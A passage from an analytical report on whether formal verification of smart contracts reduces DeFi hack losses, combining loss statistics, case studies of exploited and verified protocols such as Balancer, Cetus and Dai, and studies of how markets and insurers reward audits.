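Beyer's annual totals are $2.91 billion for 2022, $1.28 billion for 2023, $1.08 billion for 2024 and $2.36 billion for 2025. Other counts are often higher. Rezaei and colleagues cite reports of up to $2.2 billion for 2024. Hacken's total for 2025 was $4.0 billion. Trackers differ in which incidents they include and how they value stolen tokens.

Losses in 2026 far exceeded those of earlier years. In *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, Francis (2026) puts them at $8.74 billion by early November, against $2.51 billion for all of 2025. The security company CertiK counted $1.31 billion for the first half of the year in its *Hack3D* report (2026), and its online figures (2026) add $1.28 billion for the third quarter and about $6.6 billion for October. Rivas reports a CertiK figure of $268 million for November, which brings the eleven-month total to about $9.5 billion.

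Most of that came from one theft. On October 29 and 30, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World's biggest crypto heist* (2026). Issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency) quickly froze about half of it, and Binance promised to cover the losses. Matthews reports that, according to Binance's first findings, hackers may have compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to reach the systems that approve withdrawals. If so, the failure was off-chain.

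Adding Binance to Beyer's total reduces the narrow estimate from 11% to 6%, although every contract is as safe as before and the $842 million in losses has not changed. Shares of industry losses are therefore a poor guide to whether verification is worthwhile for a given protocol.

Categories also differ between trackers. CertiK put 97.1% of October's losses under "exploit", which must include Binance. Reading "exploit" as "contract bug" would mean blaming code for nearly all of that month's losses. In November, CertiK's 34 exploits cost $21.5 million, while 11 wallet compromises cost $207.6 million. The largest compromise, about $133 million, hit the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, and Rivas notes that it began with unauthorised transfers from the bank's account.

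### Comparing protocols that were and were not attacked

A list of victims cannot show whether a precaution works. If half of the victims had audits, audits might have been useless, or 90% of all protocols might have had audits and been much safer than the rest. To tell the difference, researchers also need to count the audited and unaudited protocols that escaped attack.

Zhou and colleagues attempted this for audits. They took 776 protocols on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and found that attackers had exploited 56 of them by April 2022. The victims included 23 of 563 audited protocols, or 4.09%, and 33 of 213 unaudited ones, or 15.49%. The gap is too large to be a likely result of chance, but there are several other explanations besides the audits themselves:

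- Teams that pay for audits may also hire better programmers and guard their keys more carefully.
- The researchers took audit status from databases as they stood in June 2022, after the attacks. A protocol that hired auditors because of a theft would count as audited, which makes audits look worse. One that shut down after a theft would never get an audit, which makes them look better.
- The comparison ignores how long each protocol had been running and how much money it held.

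The same researchers also tested whether precautions (audits and emergency stop functions, treated together) reduced the harm to victims, and found no strong evidence that they did (p = 0.21). This is consistent with the first result, because the test included only protocols that had suffered an incident and so could not detect attacks that an audit had prevented.

None of the datasets from Beyer, ack3, Zhou, Chaliasos or Rezaei and their colleagues records whether the victims' code was formally verified, so they don't show how much verification reduces losses. Audit results are a poor substitute because most audits include no proof.

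A proper study would start with every protocol launched in a given period, including those that later closed. For each contract version, it would record when any proof was completed, which properties the proof covered and what it assumed. It would also record deposits, age, audits and upgrades, which all affect the chance of an attack. People who did not know which contracts had proofs would classify the cause of each theft. The study would need to compare protocols over the same months, because attack rates change, most recently with the arrival of AI-assisted attacks.

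Proofs about contract code should hardly affect key thefts, so such a study could use those thefts to check for differences between teams. If verified protocols also suffered fewer key thefts, their teams were probably more careful in general, and the proofs would explain only part of any reduction in code exploits.

The study would also need a lot of data. Suppose that 2% of unverified protocols suffer a code exploit each year and that proofs prevent 30% of these, as in the earlier example. Researchers would need roughly 7,400 protocol-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two hundred verified protocols would take 37 years to supply that. If proofs prevented 80% of code exploits, each group would need about 740 protocol-years, which the same protocols could supply in under four years.

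## Case reports: formally verified contracts that failed or held

The large loss datasets don't record which victims had proofs, so the evidence on formal verification must come from individual cases. A verified contract can fail because of its specification, the prover's model, unproved code or an off-chain attack. The same problems affect other verified software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in unproved code.

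### Balancer v2

On the exchange protocol Balancer, traders swap tokens with pools funded by depositors, who hold pool tokens representing their shares of the assets. On November 3, 2025, an attacker drained pools in Balancer v2 and in copies of it run by other teams. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, put the total loss at $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. Balancer itself lost about $113 million of that, according to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*. BlockSec's *Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) mentions reported recoveries of about $45 million.

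Certora had reviewed v2's stable pools in 2022. These pools hold tokens that should trade at a nearly constant rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether on deposit. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives the two properties that the company proved:

- The sum of all users' pool tokens never exceeds the total supply.
- Nobody can create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

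These properties rule out counterfeit pool tokens. The fault was in the rounding, and the properties don't limit how much rounding can affect the price of a swap.

A pool compares two tokens of slightly different value by multiplying each amount by an exchange rate and dropping any fraction. A trader can name the amount they want to receive, and the pool then calculates what they owe. It should round the requested amount up, so that nobody pays too little, but Balancer's code rounded it down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing company OpenZeppelin, report that the attacker asked for 17 units of a token when the pool held only 18. At a rate of about 1.058, the request came to 17.98, but the pool counted it as 17.

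These are a token's smallest units. One ether contains 10^18 of them, so an error of one unit is normally negligible. It matters only when the pool is nearly empty, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 units of assets against 1,000,000 pool tokens, so each pool token is worth 1 unit. Balancer let traders combine many swaps in one transaction and settle only the net result, so an attacker could spend pool tokens they didn't yet own. The attacker borrows 999,980 pool tokens this way and swaps them for 999,980 units of assets. The pool now records 20 units of assets against 20 pool tokens. One rounding error in the attacker's favour leaves 19 units, and the price of a pool token falls to 0.95.

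The attacker must buy back 999,980 pool tokens to settle the debt. At 0.95 each, they cost 949,981 units. The attacker ends up with 50,000 units, or 5% of the original pool, from a one-unit error. Ten such errors would halve the price and yield 500,000 units. If the pool had stayed full, the same error would have lowered the price from 1 to 0.999999 and earned the attacker one unit.

The real pools used a more complicated pricing formula, but the attack followed this pattern. Barda and colleagues found that rounding could distort a balance of 8 or 9 units by up to 10%. The attacker ran at least 65 small swaps in one transaction and took about $63 million from two pools.

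With hindsight, Certora identified two other properties that would have caught the bug:

- Swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the starting amount.
- No user operation lowers the value of a pool token.

The hypothetical attack violates the rule about pool token value as soon as the price falls to 0.95. It still satisfies both properties from 2022, because nobody holds more pool tokens than exist, and the attacker deposits some assets, though too few, in exchange for the pool tokens.

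The simplified arithmetic was a weakness as well as the specification. Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simpler stand-ins to make the proofs manageable, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors. So a better property might also have passed unless Certora had modelled the real arithmetic, which is hard. For Balancer's third version, Certora proved the swap-and-return rule only on simplified pools because the full calculation was too complex for its prover. It relied on tests for the rest.

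Other specialists had come close to finding the problem. A comment in the code warned that rounding errors could arise if a later contract changed the scaling factors, and new pool types did that from July 2021. Brener and colleagues note that OpenZeppelin's audits did not cover those pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says that the firm reported the same rounding flaw in another pool type in October 2021, with "undetermined severity". When Trail of Bits reviewed the vulnerable pools in September 2022, the math library was out of scope.

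Trail of Bits adds that a loss of one unit may not look significant when a fuzzer first finds it. Recognising that the error mattered was therefore harder than finding it. A rule about the value of a pool token, checked by either a prover or a fuzzer, would have helped people see that it mattered.

Balancer never recovered commercially, and in September 2026 its chief executive proposed closing it (Harrison, 2026, *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*).

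### Bybit and the Safe wallet

Bybit, a centralised exchange, kept ether in a Safe wallet, a smart contract that releases money only after a set number of owners have signed. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, had proved properties of an early version of Safe in 2019. Bybit's wallet used a later release, which was also old by the time of the theft.

In February 2025, attackers stole between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion from Bybit's Safe wallet. They had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer but sent a different instruction for signature. That instruction, a delegate call, made the wallet run the attackers' code with full access to the wallet's data. The code then replaced the wallet's program with one they controlled.

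The failure was off-chain. The signatures were genuine, so the wallet contract worked as designed, and a proof that it never moves money without enough valid signatures would have remained true throughout the theft. A wallet that refused delegate calls to unapproved contracts would have blocked this particular route, but Bybit could have made that design choice without a proof.

Certora later reported proofs of 25 properties for Safe's version 1.5.0. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu checked that report and another on infiniFi, a protocol for stablecoin deposits, in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025). They gave GPT-5 the plain-English properties and investigated where its verdicts differed from Certora's. Across the two reports, 12 disagreements arose because the English description did not match the formal rule. For example, a description used "less than" where the rule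 used "less than or equal to".

Six more arose because Certora had run its prover on an altered contract with delegate calls disabled. The properties were false for the original code, and the reports did not disclose the change, so even a careful reader could overestimate what they covered. These proofs are unrelated to the Bybit theft, but the thieves used delegate calls, which some of the proofs left out.

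### Cetus

In May 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error to take $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's contracts are written in Move, whose designers had formal verification in mind and built a prover for the language. Far fewer developers use Move than Solidity.

Move halts a program when an addition or multiplication produces a number too large to store. It does not halt for a left shift, which multiplies a number by a power of two by moving its binary digits to the left. Digits that no longer fit are lost. Cetus relied on a math library function that was supposed to check for this before shifting, but the check used the wrong threshold.

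To see the effect in decimal, suppose a machine stores eight digits and the function multiplies by 100. Any number from 1,000,000 upwards will overflow, so the check should reject it. The faulty check rejects only numbers above 99,000,000. If someone enters 1,000,003, the result should be 100,000,300, but the machine keeps only the last eight digits and returns 300. Cetus used the result to calculate how much a depositor owed. The attacker obtained a very large share of a pool in exchange for one unit of a token and then withdrew real assets. Sui's operators froze about $162 million of the proceeds.

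Published accounts of the theft mention audits but no proof of this library. The function shifts 256-bit numbers by 64 bits and misses the overflow when the input is 2^192, so nobody can have soundly proved that it detects every overflow. The fault was therefore in unproved code. A prover would very probably have found it, because the function is short and the correct condition fits on one line, but someone would have had to write that condition.

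### Euler and Compound

The lending protocol Euler Finance had hired several reviewers before it lost $197 million in March 2023. Euler Finance's *Audits* lists Certora among them but does not explain what, if anything, Certora proved. CertiK notes that the developers introduced the flaw later, in July 2022, when they added a function that let users donate their collateral to the protocol's reserves. The protocol checked whether users could still cover their debts after ordinary transfers, but not after donations. CryptoPotato reports that the auditing firm Omniscia said after the loss that its audits had not covered the feature and that another firm had reviewed it.

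Euler's developers had already written down the rule that would have exposed the flaw: no action may leave a user's debts without enough collateral. In *euler hack poc*, a reconstruction of the attack, anajuliabit found the rule in a list of invariants among Euler's own files. Nobody had written a test for it, and the developers did not check it against every function, including new ones, a check that provers perform routinely.

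Euler's second version has such a proof. Euler Finance says the property is that a user's financial health does not change unless their balances or the prices of their assets change. Certora's *The Holy Grail* presents it as a key property of the new code. Taken literally, Euler's description would still permit the 2023 attack, because the attacker's balance changed. Whether the proof rules out a repeat depends on the formal rule behind the description.

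Compound, another lending protocol, also suffered from an update. Certora had applied its prover to earlier Compound code. In September 2021, holders of Compound's voting token, COMP, approved a change to how the protocol paid out COMP as a reward. The contract kept a running counter for each market and recorded its value when a user last collected rewards. It then paid the user in proportion to how much the counter had risen since then.

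Suppose the counter started at 100. A new user's record began at zero, so the contract had to raise it to 100 before calculating rewards. The new code did this only if the market's counter was greater than 100, instead of greater than or equal to 100. In markets where the counter was still 100, the record stayed at zero, and the user collected rewards for 100 steps that had never happened.

The mistake exposed about 280,000 COMP, worth around $80 million at the time, and a later refill of the contract exposed more. Compound's own rules delayed any repair by about a week. As with Cetus, there cannot have been a sound proof of the relevant property, here that a new user is owed nothing for the time before they joined.

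### Dai's accounting equation

Dai is a stablecoin meant to be worth about one dollar. Borrowers create it by locking up collateral in contracts run by the organisation MakerDAO. *k dss*, by Livnev, Erfurt and Lundfall, had proved what individual functions of these contracts do, using a prover built on the K Framework, a toolkit for defining programming languages precisely. MakerDAO's engineers also trusted a rule about the whole system, the "fundamental equation of Dai", under which all Dai in circulation equals all outstanding debt, whether or not collateral backs that debt.

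Barry and Kirstein report in *When Invariants Aren't* that Certora's prover found a counterexample to this equation when the team checked it in preparation for new deployments. The engineers had relied on the equation since at least 2018 and believed it could be proved. By May 2022, about $6.5 billion of Dai was in circulation.

The contract stores the debt for each type of collateral as a number of units multiplied by a rate, which grows with interest. Suppose there are 100 units at a rate of 1, for a debt of 100 Dai. A function called `fold` can lower the rate to zero, and it also lowers the recorded total of Dai, so the equation still holds. Another function, `init`, sets up new types of collateral with a rate of 1, but checks only that the current rate is zero. If someone calls `init` now, the rate returns to 1 and the debt to 100 Dai, but the recorded total doesn't change, so the equation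 is off by 100.

No money was at risk, since only MakerDAO's governance and trusted contracts could call the two functions. If they had called one after the other in the faulty order, borrowers would have owed more Dai than existed, which could have pushed its price above a dollar. The earlier proofs of individual functions could not reveal the problem, because `fold` and `init` each work as intended and the fault appears only when one follows the other.

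This is a success for formal verification, but a prover was not essential. In its 2024 comparison, Trail of Bits gave its fuzzer the same equation, and the fuzzer found a violation in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The firm estimates that writing good invariants is 80% of the work. MakerDAO had known the equation for years but had apparently never used a tool to check it across the whole contract.

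### Ethereum's deposit contract

Since 2020, people who want to help run Ethereum have locked up ether in a single deposit contract. The contract records the deposits in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into one short fingerprint. It updates the fingerprint without storing the whole list, which saves money but makes the algorithm hard to get right. An error could leave valid deposits unrecognised.

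Runtime Verification proved that the algorithm was correct and that the compiled bytecode implements it. Trail of Bits cites the first proof as an example of engineers verifying a simplified copy of a program instead of the program itself, but the second proof covers the compiled program. During this work, Runtime Verification found several serious faults, some caused by compiler bugs, and the developers fixed the faults before launch.

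The contract has since received tens of millions of ether without a known failure. That record is much weaker evidence for the value of verification than the faults found before launch, because the contract has no function for paying out ether, which leaves a thief little to attack.

### Uniswap and Morpho

The early pools of Uniswap, the best-known exchange protocol, price trades by the rule x × y = k, which means that a trade must not reduce the product of the pool's two token balances. Runtime Verification analysed the formulas of the first version in 2018 and proved limits on their rounding errors. In April 2020, an attacker took about $300,000 from one of the pools by using reentrancy to start a second trade before the first had finished. The formulas were correct, but the analysis assumed that trades happen one at a time.

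Uniswap's second version, released in May 2020, blocks reentrancy. Before launch, a group called dapp.org formally verified the version's core contracts, which went at least five years without a known theft through their code.

Uranium Finance copied Uniswap's second version and changed the fee calculation, replacing 1,000 with 10,000 in one part of the x × y = k check but not in the other. Its pools then accepted trades that left only a hundredth of the required product, and an attacker took about $50 million in April 2021. The original pools held much more money, so attackers had strong reason to look for a similar error there. Still, comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the proof from that of ordinary care, since a simple test would also have caught Uranium's mistake.

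Morpho is a lending protocol with a small core contract that nobody can change, which makes it unusually well suited to proof. Morpho's *Formal Verifications* lists its proofs by scope, date and tool. One proved rule is that a borrower's own actions can never leave their loan without enough collateral, assuming a fixed price and ignoring interest not yet added. Euler's first version broke a very similar rule.

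Morpho's proofs take prices as given, and anyone can open a lending market with a price source of their choice. In October 2024, the core contract applied its rules correctly but let someone borrow about $230,000 against a few hundred dollars of collateral, because the market's creator had configured the price source incorrectly.

### Bugs caught before release at Aave

Loss databases don't record faults that a prover finds before launch, so the best evidence for verification may be in verification firms' reports. Aave, the largest lending protocol, has commissioned many of them. Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave's protocol-V2* (2020) covers work on the main lending contract and the tokens that represent deposits and debts, done from August to October 2020, shortly before V2 launched.

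Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3* shows how verification reports record a caught bug. It marks each rule as verified, verified only under simplifying assumptions, timed out, or violated in one of the tested versions of the code. A rule that fails in an early version and holds in the final one suggests that verification led to a correction, though the mistake may have been in the rule. According to the report, the prover would miss violations that occur only when a loop runs more than twice.

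Certora (2026) claims that it and Aave eliminated "entire classes of vulnerabilities" from Aave's fourth version before release. Certora doesn't name any of them in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether ordinary testing would have found them.

Compound's third version is a better-documented example. The contract keeps 16 yes-or-no flags for each user, one per collateral type, but the code read only the first eight. A borrower with only the ninth type would have appeared to have no collateral, and others could have seized it even though the loan was fully secured. Certora's prover found the error. Trail of Bits later wrote the corresponding invariant, and its fuzzer then found the same error within minutes.

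Proofs of Aave's own code do not protect it from failures elsewhere. After the theft from Kelp DAO in April 2026, Aave suffered the largest knock-on effects of any lending protocol, according to OpenZeppelin, although nobody had exploited its contracts.

### Why quiet survival is weak evidence

Most contracts survive for years with or without formal verification. If an unverified contract has a 2% chance of a code exploit each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving five years. If a proof prevents 30% of those exploits, the chance rises to 93%. A contract is therefore almost as likely to survive five years without the proof as with it.

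Faults can also stay hidden for years. Balancer's pools contained the rounding flaw for about four years before anyone exploited it, and Dai's equation had been false in live code for more than two years. Attackers also change. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding errors a major risk.

Even the cryptography a contract relies on can become insecure. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, uses contracts that nobody can change. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Ethereum Foundation researchers have warned users to treat a cryptographic curve that Tornado Cash depends on as insecure. The service held about $491 million at the time, and its record of keeping deposits safe had not revealed the problem.

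A verified contract's survival would be stronger evidence if researchers could show that capable people had seriously tried to break it, for example through a large bounty that nobody claimed. Comparing it with near-copies that lack proofs, such as Uranium's, also helps, provided the copies hold similar amounts of money and their teams are equally careful. The most direct evidence would come from giving the same unreleased code to a verification team and a testing team, and recording which faults only one of them found.

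Verifiers can also test a specification by planting faults in the code and checking whether the proofs fail. If someone had reversed the rounding in Balancer's pools in 2022, both properties that Certora proved would presumably still have held. That would have shown, three years before the theft, that the specification did not constrain rounding.

### Summary of cases

| Case | What had been proved | Outcome | Source of the failure |
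|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer v2 | Two properties of pool tokens | $128m theft | Incomplete specification, simplified model |
| Bybit | Properties of another version of the Safe wallet | $1.4–1.5bn theft | Off-chain: altered signing page |
| Cetus | Nothing known for the faulty library | $223m theft | Unproved code |
| Euler v1 | Unclear | $197m theft | Function added later, rule never tested |
| Compound, 2021 | Properties of earlier code | About $80m exposed at first | Unproved update |
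| Dai | Behaviour of individual functions | Prover found the fault, no loss | System-wide equation never proved |
| Deposit contract | Algorithm and bytecode | No known failure | None |
| Uniswap v1 | Pricing formulas | $300,000 theft from one pool | Model assumed one trade at a time |
| Uniswap v2 | Core contracts | No known theft through core code in five years | None |
| Morpho | Loan safety and other rules | $230,000 loss in one market | Wrong price settings, outside the proof |
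| Aave | Properties of lending and token contracts | Certora reports faults removed before release | Few public details |

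## Market studies: whether depositors, investors and insurers reward assurance

Depositors and investors can push developers towards safer code by punishing protocols that fail or by favouring protocols with good assurance before anything goes wrong. Researchers have found clear signs of punishment. They have also found that audits are associated with higher deposits and token prices, but no published study appears to show that formal verification raises them further.

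### Token prices after an exploit

Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer (2025), in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, studied 22 crimes against protocols between 2020 and 2022. They recorded the price of each victim's voting token every six hours, from one day before the announcement to two days after. To remove general market movements, they compared each token's price with the prices of one to six other voting tokens that had previously moved in step with it.

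In 12 of the 22 cases, the victim's token fell significantly, by 13.5% on average. Stock prices fall much less after a security breach, by about 1% to 3.5% on average, according to reviews cited in the study.

The 13.5% average overstates the typical fall, though. It excludes the ten cases without a significant fall, including four in which the price rose significantly. One token's 59% fall also pulls up the average, and the median of the 12 is only 7%. The estimates for all 22 cases average a fall of about 5%. A fall also counted as significant if it passed a lenient test (p < 0.1) at any one of the six-hour steps, which makes false positives more likely.

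Half of the crimes exploited faulty contracts. Prices fell by about 3.5% on average after those crimes and 6.5% after the others, which included phishing and hijacked websites. With only 11 cases in each group, the difference means little, but there is no sign that investors reacted more harshly to code failures than to failures that a proof could not have prevented.

Across the 12 cases, modest percentage falls in the tokens' market value added up to about $1.3 billion, compared with $454 million in direct losses. Compound's faulty reward update in 2021 exposed about $80 million at first, and the market value of its token fell by $327 million. Its token holders, who could have paid for a proof, lost about four times the sum directly exposed. In the break-even rule, their share of the loss, b, would be about 4 instead of the 0.2 in the pessimistic example. However, the measurement stops after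 two days, and holders who keep their tokens lose nothing if the price recovers.

### Deposits after an exploit

Depositors react more strongly than token investors. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace*, by Knechel, Maex and Park, lists 28 breaches between 2020 and mid-2022 that each involved at least $1 million. Thieves took $887 million, but the total value locked (TVL) in the breached protocols fell by $10.3 billion from the day before each breach to the seventh day after it.

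Much of that $10.3 billion has other explanations. TVL falls whenever token prices do, and the second-largest fall, $2.5 billion, was at the protocol Pancake Bunny in a week when the whole crypto market crashed. Another victim, ValueDefi, was breached twice in three days, so the total counts much of the same decline twice. The median victim lost 28% of its TVL, and six of the 28 victims grew.

Regressions give a better estimate because they compare breached protocols with others over the same period. Knechel and colleagues found that a breach lowered a protocol's TVL by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method, and its token price by about 20%. The price effect is larger than in the study of 22 crimes, perhaps because that study included small thefts and phishing campaigns that had little to do with the protocol.

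Depositors also seem to notice who did the audit. TVL fell by 3 to 6 percentage points more at protocols that had recently used the breached protocol's auditor than at protocols that had recently used a different one. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, found that auditors lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share in the three months after a breach at a client, but found no detectable loss after six or twelve months.

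Failures also lead developers to buy more assurance. After six major hacks, protocols that relied on oracles became 5.1 percentage points more likely to hire a leading auditor before launch, a relative increase of about 22%. Protocols that had been hacked became 15 to 20 percentage points more likely, from a base of around 10%, to start a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

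### Balancer after the theft

Balancer's total value locked (TVL) fell from $443 million on November 3, 2025, the day of the theft, to $186 million two days later, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer reveals $128M hack details* (2025). Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Balancer Labs shuts down after $110 million hack* gives a fall from about $775 million to about $300 million. Such differences are common. According to *Towards verifiability of total value locked (TVL) in decentralized finance*, published estimates of Ethereum's TVL at the end of 2024 ranged from about $80 billion to $190 billion, partly because trackers count different deposits.

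To measure the punishment, the $113 million stolen from Balancer itself has to come off first.

| | Lower starting figure | Higher starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| TVL before | $443m | $775m |
| TVL after | $186m | $300m |
| Total fall | $257m | $475m |
| Stolen from Balancer | $113m | $113m |
| Remaining fall | $144m | $362m |
| Remaining fall as a share of deposits not stolen | 44% | 55% |

Deposits that the attacker had not touched fell by roughly half within days, partly because token prices fell. The attack did not affect the newer version of Balancer. Balancer's own token dropped by only 6%, so a study of token prices alone would have missed most of the damage.

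Balancer was already in trouble before the theft. TVL had been above $1 billion in January 2025, and depositors had already withdrawn a lot of money by the time of the exploit. By March 2026, TVL was down to about $150 million, and co-founder Fernando Martinelli announced that Balancer Labs, the company behind the protocol, would wind down (The Block, *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*, 2026). Martinelli wanted the protocol to continue with lower costs because it still earned some revenue. Harrison reports that this plan failed to restore profitability, which led to the September proposal to close the protocol. The exploit probably hastened the closure, but we can't know whether Balancer would have survived without it.

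Even the risk of losing a whole business may not justify a proof. For the hypothetical protocol from the break-even rule, a proof costs $2.4 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an exploit from 2% to 1.4%. If an exploit would destroy a business worth $100 million to its owners, the proof saves them only $0.6 million a year on average. The business would have to be worth $400 million for the savings to cover the cost. Compound's token had a market value of $3.3 billion before its 2021 error, but most protocols are worth far less than $400 million.

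Balancer had also paid for formal verification, but depositors still left in response to the theft. Fear of that response gives developers a reason to prevent thefts by whatever method is cheapest. Any reward specific to formal verification would have to appear before a theft occurs.

### Deposits and prices after an audit

Studies of whether markets reward assurance deal with audits. Bhambhwani and Huang (2023), in *Auditing decentralized finance*, examined 316 of the largest DeFi protocols and found that those with more and better auditors had higher total value locked (TVL) and more valuable tokens. After a protocol's first audit, token prices rose and TVL increased by an average of about $35 million. Well-audited protocols also lost less after the collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD in 2022, which reduced TVL across DeFi by almost 65%.

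In Duke University's *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (2023), Bourveau, Brendel and Schoenfeld estimated from 483 audit reports that token prices rose by about 10% relative to the market within two days of a report's publication. They later lowered their estimate to between 2.2% and 3.4%, using 303 reports. Both samples leave out most audited protocols, because only the larger ones have tokens with reliable price data.

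Knechel and colleagues compared each protocol with itself over time. In months when a protocol had been audited within the previous three months, its token price was about 19% higher than its own history and the general market would predict. The size of the increase depended on the auditor and the report:

- Audits by firms that attracted many mentions on Twitter went with a 30% higher price, compared with 4% for firms that attracted few.
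- Long audit reports went with a 29% higher price, compared with 11% for short ones.

Investors therefore seem to respond to signs of quality, but the auditor's fame matters at least as much as the length of its report. Investors might barely reward a proof that few people have heard of, as the lemons argument predicts.

### Whether audits cause the growth

Protocols may buy more assurance because they are already successful and can afford it. Landsman and colleagues found evidence that this partly explains the correlation. They linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Protocols that started with more deposits were more likely to hire an auditor, and those with more publicity and more dependence on outside funding were more likely to choose a leading auditor.

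Knechel and colleagues found no significant price increase in the months before an audit, which is some evidence against the explanation that rising prices alone led protocols to buy audits. But protocols often commission audits before they release a new feature or raise money, and either could raise the price even if the audit had no effect. Comparing a protocol with its own past doesn't separate these effects from the audit's.

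It is also unclear whether markets should reward the typical audit. In the simplest regressions by Landsman and colleagues, audited protocols were more likely to suffer a breach than unaudited ones, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. One likely reason is that riskier protocols seek more audits. To correct for this, the researchers compared similar protocols and used outside events that changed the demand for audits, such as a public FBI warning about DeFi exploits. After these corrections, simply having an audit was still not reliably associated with fewer breaches, but bug bounties and audits by leading firms were.

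The corrections also have weaknesses. The FBI issued its warning in 2022, when crypto prices were falling, so protocols launched afterwards may have differed in many other ways. But if the results are right, the market rewards audits at least partly for the label and not for any reduction in risk.

None of these studies separates the effect of formal verification from that of the rest of an audit. Landsman and colleagues describe formal verification as one of several methods that auditors may use "where feasible", and their group of leading firms includes CertiK, which offers it, so some of the apparent benefit of a leading auditor could come from proofs. Because they define leading firms by market share and reputation, a small company that does only rigorous proofs could fall into the lower group.

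### Insurance

Insurers have more reason than ordinary depositors to study a specification, since they pay when a contract fails. The best-known DeFi cover scheme is Nexus Mutual, which its members own. Members stake the mutual's tokens in pools that back protocols they consider safe. They earn part of the premiums and lose some of their stake if the mutual pays a claim. The pools' managers choose which protocols to cover and at what price, so a proof lowers the premium only if it persuades them that the protocol is safer.

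In principle, verification should lower insurance premiums. If a contract has a 2% yearly chance of an exploit that takes everything, the fair premium for $1 million of cover is $20,000 a year, before the insurer's costs and profit. A proof that stops 30% of exploits lowers it to $14,000. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of premiums for verified and unverified protocols, and a difference of 0.6 percentage points would be hard to detect. Premiums also depend on how much capital members have committed and on the protocol's age. Age matters a great deal, because nearly 80% of the hacks in Landsman and colleagues' data happened within six months of launch.

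Even a fair discount would do little to pay for proofs at present, because insurance probably covers no more than a few percent of DeFi deposits. If depositors insured 1% of a protocol with $1 billion in TVL, or $10 million, the discount would save them a total of $60,000 a year, compared with $2.4 million for the proof. They would have to insure $400 million for a year's savings to match that cost. The savings also go to whoever buys the insurance, usually a depositor, so the developer benefits only if cheaper cover attracts more deposits.

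Some auditors have offered a form of insurance themselves. In 2023, CertiK introduced a plan to compensate clients for up to $2 million in losses from hacks after one of its audits. Even people who can't read code can learn something from such an offer, because the auditor loses money if its audit is wrong. But $2 million would have covered less than 2% of Balancer's loss.

### Aave, Morpho and their rivals

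Aave and Morpho, two of the largest lending protocols, publicise their proofs, and both have done well. On October 26, 2026, Aave had about $17.6 billion in total value locked (TVL) and Morpho about $11.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Drops 1.8% as Weekly Changes Split Across Major Protocols* (2026). Together they held about a third of the $87.8 billion in all of DeFi, although some deposits may be counted twice.

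Large lenders that never bought a proof are hard to find, so it is difficult to compare verified lenders with unverified ones. Compound, Euler and MakerDAO have also used formal verification, with very different results. Proofs are not enough to keep a protocol's customers, as Compound's decline shows. Its TVL was about $18 billion just before its error in 2021, and it has since fallen far behind Aave, even though Certora worked for both.

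Aave and Morpho also have other advantages. Aave was early and attracts borrowers because it already has large deposits. Since January 2025, the exchange Coinbase has offered its customers loans through Morpho, which brought in people who may never have heard of the protocol. Coinbase might have chosen Morpho partly because of its proofs. If so, the proofs brought Morpho business through one well-informed partner, while ordinary depositors ignored them. TVL figures can't show whether the proofs influenced Coinbase's choice.

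### How to isolate the effect of formal verification

Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, reported that no one had studied how formal verification affects people's willingness to use a product. They proposed telling users of MakerDAO's protocol which properties had been proved, and measuring whether more people adopted products based on it.

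A randomised experiment could build on that proposal. A website that lists lending protocols could choose one with both audits and a proof, then randomly show each visitor the audits alone, the audits plus the words "formally verified", or the audits, those words and a plain explanation of what the proof covers. Because all visitors would see the same protocol, its size, reputation and interest rates could not explain any difference in deposits between the groups. If the label alone raised deposits as much as the label with the explanation, depositors would be rewarding the words without much regard to what had been proved.

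Such an experiment is practical. If 5% of visitors normally make a deposit, researchers would need about 8,200 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. The main limitation is that most of the money in DeFi may belong to a few large investors who do not choose protocols from a website.

Researchers could test those investors and insurers with descriptions of fictional protocols that are identical except that some have no proof, some a trivial one and some a thorough one. Each underwriter would receive one description at random and quote a premium. Lower premiums for the thorough proof than for the trivial one would show that these professionals can tell the difference and are willing to pay for it.

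## Surveys and contracts: who uses formal verification and what they pay

Few smart contract developers use formal verification regularly, but some of the largest protocols pay for it every year. These protocols still spend most of their security budgets on other things. The companies that sell proofs also sell a lot of ordinary code review.

### What developers report

The broadest evidence comes from the Solidity Team's *Solidity Developer Survey 2025* (2026). The team that maintains the language collected 1,095 usable responses from 87 countries in February and March 2026. It did not ask about formal verification in general or about commercial provers such as Certora's. It did ask about the SMTChecker, the prover that comes with the Solidity compiler, and 854 people answered:

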